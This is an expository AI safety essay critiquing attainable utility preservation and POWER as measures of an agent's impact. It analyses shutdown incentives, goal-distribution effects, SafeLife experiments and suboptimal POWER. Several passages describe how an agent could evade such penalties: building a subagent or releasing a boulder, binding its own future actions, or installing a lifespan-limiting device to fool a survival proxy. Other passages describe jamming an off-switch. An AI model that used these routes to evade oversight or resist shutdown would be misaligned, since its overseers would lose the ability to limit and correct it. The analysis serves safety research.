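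The reported match is hard to reconcile with the formula. On Options, AUP's average advantage of 15.59 for random goals implies that the ordinary agent lost roughly that much average attainable utility by wedging the crate. At λ = 0.01, the signed formula would give a bonus of about 0.15 for the same push. The task reward was only 0.004 per step at the goal square, or at most 0.08 over an episode of 20 steps. An agent that maximized the signed formula should therefore have wedged the crate, which the AUP agent avoided doing. The appendix that describes the test does not explain this discrepancy. The agent may have failed to learn the most rewarding plan, or the code may have differed from the printed formula. Either way, the match is weak evidence that a signed penalty is safe.

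The researchers also didn't run the signed version on the off-switch map. There, rewarding losses would give an agent a reason to accept shutdown, and even to shut itself down. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down.

### The sign that each argument supports

If the agent will reliably learn its true goal and nobody needs to stop it, the delayed specification game supports penalizing losses and rewarding gains. If rewarding gains seems dangerous, penalizing losses alone still gives the agent an incentive to preserve options. If people may need to switch off or modify an agent that pursues a flawed goal, there is reason to penalize gains relative to what would happen if the agent did nothing, but this gives no reason to reward losses.

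AUP's absolute value penalizes both losses, which the first argument supports, and gains, which only the second supports. This is a sensible compromise for a designer worried about both problems, but nobody has derived it from the game. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't shown any existing method to be a solution, and wrote that the choice between signed, decrease-only and absolute differences "remains more of an art than a science". The thesis leaves open whether an optimal AUP agent's shortfall in the game has a guaranteed limit.

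The compromise works badly when something is going wrong on its own. Suppose a pipe is about to burst over the factory's stockroom and the robot could close the valve. AUP penalizes closing the valve as much as bursting a sound pipe, if the same auxiliary goals are at stake. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for closing the valve, and in the delayed game the robot would earn a bonus for it. The AUP penalty can't distinguish the case of the pipe from that of the worker at the off-switch, because in both the robot prevents a fall in its own attainable utilities.

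When nothing changes until the agent acts and γ is near 1, the choice between AUP and a penalty on losses alone hardly matters, because any gain from a single action is tiny compared with the possible loss.

Penalizing gains also protects only some kinds of correction. Suppose the worker leaves the robot running and sends it a new reward function, and the robot can block the message. The robot's body and surroundings are the same whether or not it does. Attainable utility measures what the robot could achieve if it pursued each auxiliary goal, regardless of the goal it actually pursues, so blocking the message changes none of the auxiliary Q-values and receives no penalty under any of the five rules.

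## How the choice of goals changes the measured power

Almost every POWER figure so far assumes the same goal distribution D, in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The definition allows other distributions, which can reverse the ranking of two states. In an extreme case from Turner and colleagues, D contains a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 for being switched off and 0 for anything else. The switched-off state has the highest possible POWER, because an agent in it collects a reward of 1 at every future step. A robot that has permanently jammed its off-switch has a POWER of 0, even though it can go anywhere in the factory.

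Under this goal, a robot that is still running but one step from shutdown also has a POWER of 1, since the formula leaves out the current reward. Being active doesn't lower that robot's POWER, as long as it can still shut down.

### Mixing in a wish to be switched off

A distribution is more likely to include a few such goals than to consist entirely of them. Suppose a worker is about to switch the robot off for good. The robot can do nothing, or it can jam the switch permanently and then settle in any of three rooms. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, its POWER is 3/4 if it stays active and 1/2 if it is off, so jamming the switch increases its POWER by 0.25.

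Now let a share w of the goals want only shutdown, while the rest stay uniform. A shutdown goal is worth 0 to the active robot and 1 to the robot that is off, so

POWER if active = (1 − w) × 3/4

POWER if off = (1 − w) × 1/2 + w

The gain from staying active is the difference, 0.25 − 1.25w, which reaches zero at w = 0.2. We can combine the two kinds of goal this way because POWER under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of POWER under each, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves (Proposition F.253).

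Attainable utility distance, which averages the absolute changes, combines in the same way. The normalized distance between the two situations is 2 × 4/5 − 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.35 for the uniform goals and 1 for the shutdown goals, so under the mixture it is 0.35 + 0.65w.

| Share of goals that want only shutdown | Gain in POWER from staying active | Normalized distance | Share of all goals that favor staying active |
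|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.415 | 67.5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 0.3 | −0.125 | 0.545 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.675 | 37.5% |

At w = 0.2, staying active changes how well almost every goal can be achieved, but average power stays the same. Uniform goals that prefer one of the rooms add 0.24 to the average change, while uniform goals that prefer being off subtract 0.04 and shutdown goals subtract 0.2. The gains and losses cancel in the average, whereas the average absolute change across goals is 0.48.

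A designer might add shutdown goals to the auxiliary set, hoping to make the robot easier to turn off. This works under AUP, because the penalty for jamming the switch grows with w. But a signed penalty, which penalizes gains in average power and rewards losses, would reward the robot for resisting shutdown once w is above 0.2, because jamming the switch then lowers its average power compared with doing nothing.

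The last column of the table shows that when w is between 0.2 and 1/3, jamming the switch lowers POWER even though it increases attainable utility for most goals. Each shutdown goal loses 1, while a typical uniform goal gains much less, so the shutdown goals bring the average down despite being a minority.

### Reward scale as a hidden weight

A goal's contribution to POWER depends on the units of its rewards, and those units are arbitrary. Suppose one agent receives a reward of 10 for being switched off, another receives 1, and neither receives anything otherwise. The two agents behave identically, but the first one's goal contributes ten times as much to POWER.

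Suppose the shutdown goals give a reward of m instead of 1. The gain from staying active becomes 0.25 × (1 − w) − mw, which is zero at w = 1/(1 + 4m). With m = 10, the gain disappears when one goal in 41 is a shutdown goal. With m = 0.1, it disappears when about 71% of goals are. Multiplying a goal's rewards by ten therefore has the same effect on the average as including ten copies of the goal, even though it changes no optimal plan.

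Rescaling every goal in the same way doesn't change how states rank by POWER. The thesis shows that multiplying all rewards by m and adding a constant b turns each state's POWER into m × POWER + b (Proposition F.260). Attainable utility distance is multiplied by m and unaffected by b, and the probability that a given plan is optimal doesn't change.

The normalized version of AUP divides by the total of the no-op Q-values, which cancels this common factor. When the factory robot breaks the vase, its Q-value for the shelving goal falls from 0.81 to 0, while its Q-value for the running goal stays at 1. The normalized penalty is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45, and it does not change if the designer multiplies both auxiliary rewards by 100.

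If the designer multiplies only the running goal by 100, the penalty for breaking the vase drops from 0.45 to 0.81/100.81, or 0.008. Adding a constant to the rewards also changes the penalty, because it raises the no-op total without affecting the differences. At γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step for both goals adds 20 to that total and cuts the penalty from 0.45 to 0.04.

Dividing by the no-op total also makes the penalty large wherever doing nothing would leave the agent with little attainable utility. In the original off-switch example, the absolute differences add up to 1.71 and the no-op total is only 0.1, so the normalized penalty for jamming the switch is 17.1 instead of 0.855. At λ = 0.5, the robot would now accept shutdown. The division would also magnify the penalty for closing a valve just before a pipe bursts, if the flood would have ruined most of the auxiliary goals.

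Putting every goal on its own scale from 0 to 1 before averaging removes the hidden weights. Heitzig and Potham do this by defining a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and the person's capability for it as a discounted probability, which can't exceed 1. They note that this prevents a single goal with unbounded utility from dominating the total. Giving every goal the same range replaces the accidental weighting with a deliberate decision that all goals matter equally.

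### Small errors in the distribution

Nobody can specify D exactly, so it matters how much a small error in D can change the results. For rewards between 0 and 1, the thesis proves that a state's POWER under two distributions differs by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of goals. Replacing a share w of uniform goals with shutdown goals gives a total variation distance of w, so each state's POWER changes by at most w, and the difference in POWER between two states changes by at most 2w. This bound guarantees that the gain of 0.25 from staying active persists while w is below 0.125, though it actually persists until w reaches 0.2.

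Total variation distance can be large even when goals are nearly the same. If D contains one goal and a single reward in it changes from 1 to 0.99, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, and the bound is useless. A second bound in the thesis handles such cases by using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which rewards must change, summed over states, to turn one distribution into the other. In this example the distance is 0.01, so POWER changes by at most 0.01.

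The Wasserstein distance adds up errors over states, so an error of 0.01 in each of 1,000 states can make the distance 10. POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, so if no reward is off by more than 0.01, POWER can't be either, however many states there are. This limit is simpler to derive and, for small errors spread over many states, tighter than the one based on the Wasserstein distance.

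The thesis leaves the Wasserstein bound for normalized attainable utility distance as a conjecture, but it appears to follow from a short argument. Raising the reward of one state by some amount raises the normalized attainable utility of any situation by between zero and that amount. The difference in this utility between two situations therefore changes by no more than that. Changing the rewards one state at a time gives the bound for each goal, and averaging over goals extends it to the distribution.

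A small change in the distribution over goals can change which actions are optimal far more abruptly than it changes POWER. Suppose an agent's only goal gives a tiny reward in its current state, and a second distribution moves that reward to a neighboring state. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is almost zero and POWER barely changes, but the probability that staying put is optimal drops from 1 to 0.

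Some large changes in D also preserve a ranking. If we double the rewards in the three rooms, or remove every reward for being off, the active robot's lead over the robot that is off grows. The thesis uses transformations like these to extend its comparisons beyond identically distributed rewards. Other large changes reverse the ranking, as the shutdown goals do. The bounds don't determine which distribution a designer should start from.

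### Random goals in SafeLife

Crude goals have sometimes been good enough. Five random reward functions sufficed in the gridworlds. According to the thesis, this was surprising because, if the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, one would have to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that resembled the designers' true objective.

SafeLife, the setting of the thesis's second chapter, has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. No cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The agent earns reward for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells don't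 affect its reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

The researchers used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to generate the auxiliary reward. Giving every possible view of the grid its own random reward would have made the auxiliary goal almost impossible to learn. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained the autoencoder on what it saw. The autoencoder compressed each view into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for this reward, and then trained with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

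The researchers compared against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. For each task, they generally used four sets of eight random environments and trained each kind of agent five times per set.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
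| Create gray cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. The researchers had tuned its settings only on the first task, where it did best. They also tested a plain penalty on change from the initial state. On the second and third tasks, the agent caused fewer side effects under this penalty than under AUP, probably because little moves on those maps without the agent, but it also earned less reward. On the fourth task, where yellow cells keep appearing on their own, the agent under the plain penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

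The auxiliary goal is not quite random. An encoding that helps reconstruct what the agent sees has to depend on something that varies in its surroundings, which in SafeLife means patterns of cells. One variant came closer to a random goal by using a random projection of a shrunken image as its auxiliary reward, with no autoencoder. It had about as many side effects as PPO when removing red cells, and did slightly worse than AUP on both measures in the task with more green cells. The thesis contradicts itself about the fourth task, first describing the variant's performance as extremely poor and then reporting that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects.

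More elaborate goals didn't clearly help. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with its default settings earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of the side effects. Encodings with more dimensions tended to increase side effects, and the researchers found that the resulting goals were harder to learn. The results of using four or eight goals instead of one surprised them, because additional goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting the task. The harm from a poorly learned Q-value may outweigh the benefit of an extra goal. The weight λ also had a limited useful range. The agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values.

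The experiments have two further limits. The researchers evaluated the agents on the environments in which they had trained, except in some runs that used a new environment for every episode. AUP also sometimes learned the task faster than PPO, so the researchers suggested that the penalty was acting as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards its task. If so, some of AUP's success had little to do with preserving the ability to achieve other goals.

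### Goals about dust

SafeLife's green cells are large, visible features of a simple world. In a more realistic environment, no one cares about most differences between states, and random goals would be as likely to reward those differences as the ones people care about.

Suppose the factory robot can choose in the long run between leaving a vase whole and breaking it. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, it has two possible outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. Breaking the vase leaves one outcome and a POWER of 1/2, a loss of 0.17. Now suppose the description of the same factory also records which of 1,000 patterns the dust on the floor forms, and the robot can arrange the dust as it likes. It then has 2,000 outcomes before it breaks the vase and 1,000 afterwards, so breaking the vase reduces its POWER by 0.0005.

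If the robot instead glues the dust in place and spares the vase, it has two outcomes left and loses 0.33. The penalty for gluing the dust would be more than 600 times the penalty for breaking the vase, so no value of λ could deter the robot from breaking the vase while still letting it glue the dust.

Putting the dust beyond the robot's control wouldn't help much. Suppose the dust resettles at random at every step. A goal's long-run rewards for a whole vase and for a broken one are then separate averages of 1,000 uniform draws. Both averages are close to 1/2 for almost every goal, so breaking the vase lowers the measured power by only about 0.005.

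A defender of random goals could answer that even a goal about dust requires electricity, time and freedom of movement, so an action that changes the agent's power will still affect nearly all random goals. This is true for the off-switch: if the robot would otherwise be off for good, and can arrange the dust in 1,000 ways after jamming the switch, its measured power rises by about 0.5. But the vase is no use for arranging dust, so random goals may be much better for detecting changes in an agent's own power than for protecting particular things that people value.

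The designer could give the agent a coarser view of the world, as the autoencoder did, so that states differing only in dust look the same. This view must still include everything important, such as a poisonous gas that is hard to detect. The designer could also choose auxiliary goals related to the job. In a hypothetical example from the thesis, an agent learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeps its Q-values for all three when it moves on to a more ambitious task. It would then receive a penalty for interfering with vases, cleanliness or equipment, in proportion to how much it interferes. The designer wouldn't have to list all the ways to break a vase, but would still have to think of including vases in the training.

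### When neutral distributions disagree

Uniform rewards are one of many reward distributions that favor no state in advance, so that property alone doesn't justify choosing them when nothing is known about an agent's goals. The choice among these distributions can change which of two situations gives the agent more power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves this by comparing two kinds of control over a set of outcomes.

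Suppose two agents each face ten possible outcomes. One has a veto, so it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. The other has a boost, which gives any one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/12 and the rest 1/12 each. The table shows the average utility each agent can expect under three distributions that all treat the ten outcomes alike.

| Goal distribution | Veto | Boost |
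|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform utilities | 0.55 | 0.57 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so the veto suits it better. An agent that is hard to please wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome, so it does better with the boost. Averaged over a mixture of both kinds of goal, the boost is better when more than 3/8 of the goals belong to hard-to-please agents.

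The paper's theorem is about what agents with randomly generated goals would choose. It covers any distribution over goals that treats outcomes alike, rules out no goal, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. The easy-to-please and hard-to-please distributions rule out some goals, but distributions that rule out none can come arbitrarily close to them. So no ranking of all situations can predict, for every distribution the theorem covers, which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose. An average over D ranks every pair of situations, but its predictions may be wrong for agents whose goals come from a different distribution.

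Comparisons by set inclusion hold whatever the goals are, because no goal is worse off in a situation that offers everything another does. In the mixture with shutdown goals, for example, if the robot could postpone shutdown without disabling the switch, it could still be off in the long run if its goal required it. It would then have four possible outcomes, including being off. With γ near 1, its gain in POWER over being off for good would be 0.3 × (1 − w), which is never negative. In the original example, the result depended heavily on w because the robot gained three options by destroying a fourth, being off.

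The paper also describes a stronger relation, in which an agent in one situation can improve on everything the other offers, whatever its goal. Every agent that cares which outcome occurs would strictly prefer the more powerful situation. A general-purpose resource such as money might come close to providing this advantage. The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any alternative for any goal, and an agent would have nearly as much reason to want an ability close to it. Most real choices, however, close off some possibilities while opening others. The paper suggests that in a world with many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and can rule out things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. For such choices, whether an option increases power depends on which goals are included in the average.

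### Rules for adding up goals

Someone who has chosen a list of goals must still decide how to combine them. POWER takes a plain average. Heitzig and Potham instead start with seven axioms for measuring a person's power and work out which formula satisfies them all. The table compares their requirements with a plain average of a person's capabilities, which gives every goal the same weight.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does a plain average satisfy it? |
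|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the number of goals at each level of capability matters | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Power varies continuously and rises whenever any capability does | Yes |
| Independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect their order | Yes |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't attain changes nothing | No |
| Reliability | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | No |
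| Delay | Discounting every capability by the same factor preserves the order | Yes |
| Composition | If a person acts in two separate worlds and each goal combines a goal from both, the powers add up | No |

The first four axioms imply that one must transform each capability separately and add the results, possibly adjusting the total. The reliability axiom requires the transformation to curve upwards, so that an increase in capability counts for more when it is already high. The delay axiom narrows the transformation to raising each capability to a power ζ greater than 1, and the composition axiom makes the final adjustment a logarithm. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

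Suppose a person has a 0.5 chance of attaining whichever of two goals they pursue. A change in circumstances then raises the chance for one goal to 0.9 and lowers it for the other to 0.1. The plain average is 0.5 before and after. With ζ = 2, the sum of squares rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so the person's power rises from −1 to about −0.29 bits. The average absolute change, which AUP would penalize, is 0.4.

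The reliability axiom makes sense for a person who can choose among goals, since one dependable option is often worth more than two doubtful ones. It makes less sense for an agent with a single unknown correct goal, because that goal may be the one that fell to 0.1. For such an agent, a designer might prefer a curve that bends the other way and gives extra weight to goals already hard to attain.

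Neutrality also has a problem, because the measured power depends on how finely one divides the goals. Suppose one person has the key to a library with eight books and another has the key to a garden with sixteen benches. If the list contains a goal for reading each book and a single goal for being in the garden, the first person has 3 bits of power and the second has 0. If it instead contains a goal for sitting on each bench and a single goal for being in the library, the first has 0 bits and the second has 4. Both lists satisfy Heitzig and Potham's only condition on the set of goals, which is that every state of the world must belong to at least one of them.

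They propose taking the goals from the way large language models represent human goals and states of the world. This list would contain far fewer goals about dust than a random one and would need no data on what any particular person wants. It could still give some goals too much weight, since a goal that people describe in twenty slightly different ways might count twenty times.

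## Influence that the measure misses

POWER assumes that an agent knows the best policy for every goal, and it describes one agent at a time. An agent can therefore gain influence by learning, or by handing its work to another system, while its POWER stays the same.

### The power to win the lottery

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that it seems wrong to say a person has the power to win the lottery with high probability, even though some policy they could follow tomorrow leads to the winning ticket.

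The factory robot can have the same kind of power at a locked door. Suppose it is in a vestibule, where a four-digit code opens the door to eight rooms and the keypad accepts only one attempt. The robot can settle in the vestibule or in any room it reaches, rewards are independent and uniform, and γ is near 1. An optimal policy types the right code whenever one of the eight rooms is best, so the robot's POWER is 9/10, the average of the best of nine draws. A robot that doesn't know the code will almost certainly stay in the vestibule, where the reward averages 1/2.

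If the robot then reads the code on a clipboard, its real prospects rise from about 0.5 to 0.9, but its POWER was already 0.9. An AUP penalty calculated from optimal Q-values is zero for this step, because the robot stays in the vestibule whether it reads the clipboard or does nothing.

This mistake doesn't arise when the outcome depends on luck. If the keypad drew its code at random after the robot had typed, no policy could do better than one chance in 10,000, and optimal value would reflect that. The mistake arises when a fact is already settled but the agent doesn't know it. A designer can handle some of these cases by including the agent's beliefs in the state, so that no policy can use information the agent lacks. This doesn't help if the agent has all the information but can't work out the answer, for instance if the password is the solution to a hard mathematical problem printed on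 the door.

The thesis therefore defines a second quantity, suboptimal POWER. Let pol be a function that takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows. If V_pol(s) is the expected discounted reward from following that policy, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1

POWER_pol(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_pol(s) − R(s)]

Ordinary POWER is the special case in which pol always returns an optimal policy. No other choice of pol can give a higher value, so ordinary POWER never understates how well an agent can do. But a penalty depends on changes in POWER, and ordinary POWER can stay constant while the agent's real ability increases sharply.

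In the thesis's example, an agent at a fork has 10^(10^10) possible actions (a 1 followed by ten billion zeros). Half lead left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final room and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third room, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random soon finds both rooms on the left and the fifth room, but has practically no chance of finding the third or fourth. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, its suboptimal POWER is as follows.

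| What the agent knows | At the fork | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three of the rooms | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At first the agent acts at random whatever its goal, so it can expect only the utility of an average room. Later it can pick the best of three rooms, and finally the best of five. Ordinary POWER favors going right from the beginning, since there are three rooms on the right and two on the left. But two of the rooms on the right are hidden, and for an agent that doesn't know about them, going left leaves it more power it can use, because it can choose between two rooms there and would have only one on the right.

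### Learning as a gain in power

The agent's suboptimal POWER at the fork rises from 1/2 to 5/6 without the agent moving. According to the thesis, a bounded agent can gain power in two ways, by improving its policies or by moving to a state where its existing policies are worth more.

AUP as tested captures at most the second. The agents used learned Q-values, so their knowledge did affect the penalty. But at each step they compared an action with the no-op using the same Q-values. When an agent learns something, both sides of the comparison change together, so the difference between them doesn't include the improvement. To penalize self-improvement, a designer would have to evaluate each action with the policies the agent would know afterwards. Reading the clipboard would then count as a gain of 0.4 over doing nothing.

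The same rule would penalize learning to do the job. At the fork, finding the three ordinary rooms adds 1/4, while finding the two hidden ones adds 1/12. A penalty proportional to the gain is three times as large for finding the ordinary rooms as for discovering two actions that almost nobody could find. It would be hard to set λ so that the agent could still train but had no incentive to acquire unusual abilities.

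Suboptimal POWER also misses resources that the agent can't use yet. A robot that picks up a key without knowing which door it opens gains no suboptimal POWER, even though it may find the door later. Ordinary POWER counts the key immediately, which is more cautious.

A designer could base the function pol on the policies that an actor of roughly human ability would find, instead of on the agent's own knowledge. This is close to Turner's appeal to power as people perceive it. Shah objected that measuring power relative to the beliefs of a less capable actor ignores the AI system's own understanding of the world. If the system can see a use for some object that no human would notice, a measure based on human policies won't count taking the object as a gain in power.

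### A second robot

An agent can also extend its influence by creating another agent. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, observed that an AI could achieve many of the goals it might have by creating a powerful subagent with a suitable goal. Doing so also tends to get around restrictions such as a limit on the AI's resources or an order to stay in a certain space. Forbidding subagents would require defining them, and *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an imperfect definition just gives the AI a reason to build something that the definition narrowly fails to cover.

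Armstrong later applied the objection to attainable utility in *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful. In his toy world, a robot has to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor lined with alcoves. The alcoves contain teleporters, which stand for any source of great power. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which the robot can do only by teleporting. If the reward for the red button is 1 and γ = 0.9, this goal is worth 0.729 (0.9³) to a robot two moves from a teleporter and 0.81 to a robot one move away. So far, a large enough penalty works as intended, making the robot weave down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter.

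Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. The second robot walks to a teleporter, becomes powerful and presses the blue button. The first robot stays two moves from a teleporter throughout, so its auxiliary goal is still worth 0.729 and it incurs no penalty. This plan is better whenever building takes sufficiently less time than walking.

The penalty misses the second robot because each auxiliary Q-value measures only how well the first robot could do if it switched to a particular goal. Everything else, including the machine it has built, counts as part of the environment. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could tell it to press the red button, and the penalty would register the increase in what the first robot could achieve. So the penalty discourages building an obedient tool more than building a machine that nobody controls, roughly the opposite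 of what a designer would want.

Stepwise inaction makes the problem worse. Once the second robot is running, the first can do nothing from then on, and its penalty is zero whatever happens around it. Armstrong found that under the baseline of never having acted, a subagent could still get around the penalty on gains, which is the half of AUP meant to limit power. To his surprise, it could not, in general, get around the penalty on losses. If the second robot smashes a vase, the first can no longer shelve it, and the penalty includes that loss whichever robot caused it.

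One possible repair is to add the second robot's attainable utilities to the penalty. Armstrong responded by replacing the second robot with a boulder that the first robot sends rolling towards the blue button. A boulder has no policies, so it has no attainable utilities to add. Another repair is to penalize any change in how far the auxiliary goals are achieved, whoever achieves them, but this would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at those goals.

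The objection also applies without a second object. Suppose the factory robot has to pass a control panel, and being within reach of the panel raises many of its attainable utilities. If it first locks its arm for the trip, passing the panel raises none of them. That may be harmless, but the designer wanted the robot to be unable to operate the panel, and the penalty now requires only that the robot not operate it. Armstrong thought the general problem was that when a penalty depends on what an agent could do later, the agent can reduce it by restricting what it will be able to do.

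Turner accepted that the agent can make the formal measure stop tracking its actual powers. In a comment on *Appendix*, he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, but compared it to the easier part of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. He thought the problem came from a design choice rather than the difficulty of specifying what people value. Another reader asked how an agent that starts under a heavy penalty for gaining power could gain the ability to build a subagent. Armstrong replied that the agent has that ability from the start, and that building one doesn't trigger the penalty.

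Turner also said that critics had repeatedly declared AUP doomed by problems that he then solved. Armstrong answered that people had repeatedly declared impact measures successful before he broke them. Neither track record is much evidence of how the next attempt will go. The examples prove that the loophole exists for an agent that can build and program machines or bind its own future actions. But they are thought experiments in small worlds designed to show the loophole, so they can't be used to estimate how often a learning agent would find it.

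### Survival as the only auxiliary goal

In early 2020, Turner considered how to adapt AUP to an agent that can compute optimal policies instantly. He began by replacing the random auxiliary goals with a single goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is active.

Survival looked like a good proxy for power because almost anything that makes an agent powerful also helps it stay active. Resources, control over its surroundings and freedom from shutdown all raise the attainable utility of survival. Turner thought that if the comparison with inaction covered a long enough period, the penalty would apply to all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios without any information about human values.

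The proxy has a ceiling, however. If an agent has the same chance h of being destroyed or switched off at each step, its attainable utility for survival is 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). At γ = 0.996, this is about 72 when h is 1%, about 200 when h is 0.1% and about 244 when h is 0.01%, and it can never exceed 250. An agent whose h is already 0.01% can therefore gain at most about 6 more, even if it takes over everything else in the factory.

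Turner's own objection was that a very capable agent could exploit the difference between surviving and getting what it wants. For example, it might build a device that monitors its behavior and cuts its lifespan back to the original level if it ever starts to pursue survival. Its measured ability to survive would not change, while its ability to pursue its actual goal could grow without limit. The same trick works against random auxiliary goals, since they are also used to measure what the agent could do if it wanted something else.

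### Penalizing success at the agent's own task

Turner next proposed removing the agent's motive for seeking power by replacing the auxiliary goals with the task reward R, which is the version that Shah criticized. The agent can't become better at R without raising its attainable utility for R, so the lifespan trick no longer works. The agent maximizes R minus a penalty, but the penalty is never negative, so the agent's attainable utility for this combined reward can't exceed its attainable utility for R.

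He made three further changes. The penalty now ignores immediate reward and counts only changes in what the agent can achieve afterwards. It applies only to gains, because an agent that follows a modest plan will often let opportunities pass. It also divides each gain by how much better the best available action is than doing nothing. This last change addresses a problem with optimal value. Thought experiments about confining a superintelligent system to a box suggested to Turner that confinement barely lowers its attainable utility, since some policy would get it out. Differences in attainable utility may therefore be tiny even when a great deal is at stake. The division gives an action that follows the best plan a substantial penalty even if the absolute gain is small.

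When the factory robot is in the doorway and γ = 0.9, rolling straight ahead raises its discounted future prospects by 0.09 over the no-op. Rolling ahead is also the best action and beats the no-op by 0.09, so this penalty is exactly λ. The last move, which delivers the cart, uses up the opportunity and has no penalty. The table gives the total for several plans, including one in which the worker has a hand on the off-switch.

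| Plan | Discounted reward minus penalties |
|---|---|
| Roll straight ahead and break the vase | 0.9 − λ |
| Go round the vase | 0.81 − 0.9λ |
| Start one step further back, then roll straight ahead | 0.81 − 1.9λ |
| Jam the off-switch, then roll straight ahead | 0.81 − 1.9λ |

Going round the vase is worth exactly 0.9 times as much as breaking it. So the robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.9 and does nothing if λ is above 0.9, and no value of λ makes it take the detour. By this point, Turner had stopped trying to prevent every side effect and wanted only to prevent catastrophes caused by gaining power. But the last two rows are also equal, so the robot's penalty for jamming an off-switch is the same as its penalty for starting a harmless journey one step further away.

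This fits Shah's view that such a penalty mostly discourages the pursuit of long-term reward. He liked AUP mainly because a varied set of goals is a good proxy for power that departs from intuition only in strange circumstances or when an agent is deliberately trying to defeat it. Without those goals, he would prefer satisficing or quantilization, because both are simpler. A satisficing agent stops at a good enough result, while a quantilizing agent picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

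A reader raised a related worry, that the penalty discourages sensible long-term plans that involve no power over anyone. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for sorting parcels, and one step of maintenance, which has no reward, would permanently raise this to 1.2. At γ = 0.9, sorting forever is worth 10, and doing the maintenance first is worth 10.8. Sorting has no penalty because it leaves the robot's future prospects unchanged. Maintenance has a penalty of λ, so the robot never does it if λ is above 0.8. Turner sympathized and thought there might be a better way to formalize doing a task without gaining power to do it.

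Dividing by the advantage of the best action gives the agent another way to reduce its penalty. If the best action would gain 100 and the agent takes one that gains 20, the penalty is 0.2λ. If the best action gains only 20, the penalty for taking it is the full λ. An agent could therefore try to arrange situations in which an enormous gain is available, so that smaller gains are penalized less. Turner replied that designers can bound the reward, and that the penalty only has to be much larger for catastrophic plans than for reasonable ones, for instance ten times as large. That margin is an assumption about the environment and the task, and it does not hold in the factory example.

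The subagent objection also still applies after all these changes. A subagent that restrains the first agent can make all of that agent's actions equivalent to doing nothing, which removes later penalties. The subagent can then pursue R itself. Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that this problem has no clean solution, and said he didn't consider the final formula safe for a very advanced agent.

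### Measuring power without penalizing it

Suppose an inspector calculates the robot's POWER once a day and nothing in the robot's reward depends on the result. The robot then has no reason to build a device that would shorten its life, or to stand idle while another machine works just because idling carries no penalty. Those failures come from the penalty, which gives the robot an incentive to keep a number low.

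The inspector would still be wrong about the robot that has just learned the door code, because the definition of POWER assumes optimal policies. Suboptimal POWER corrects this error if the inspector can find out which policies the robot knows. The ceiling on survival would also remain, because the chosen distribution contains only one goal.

A subagent is harder to classify. If the second robot takes no orders, the first hasn't become more able to achieve a range of goals, so its unchanged POWER is correct. But it doesn't follow that the first robot's goal will have no more influence on the factory than before. The inspector can also look for other machines and calculate their POWER, although that won't help with a boulder.

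If the second robot helps only with the first robot's actual task, the definition itself is inadequate, at least for limiting influence. Suppose D gives equal weight to 1,000 goals, and the help raises the normalized attainable utility of one of them from 0.1 to 1. Average attainable utility rises by only 0.0009. Giving the actual task half of the total weight would make the rise 0.45, which an inspector would notice. But a penalty that used this weighting would also penalize a robot for ordinary progress on its own task.

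## What the power-seeking theorems prove

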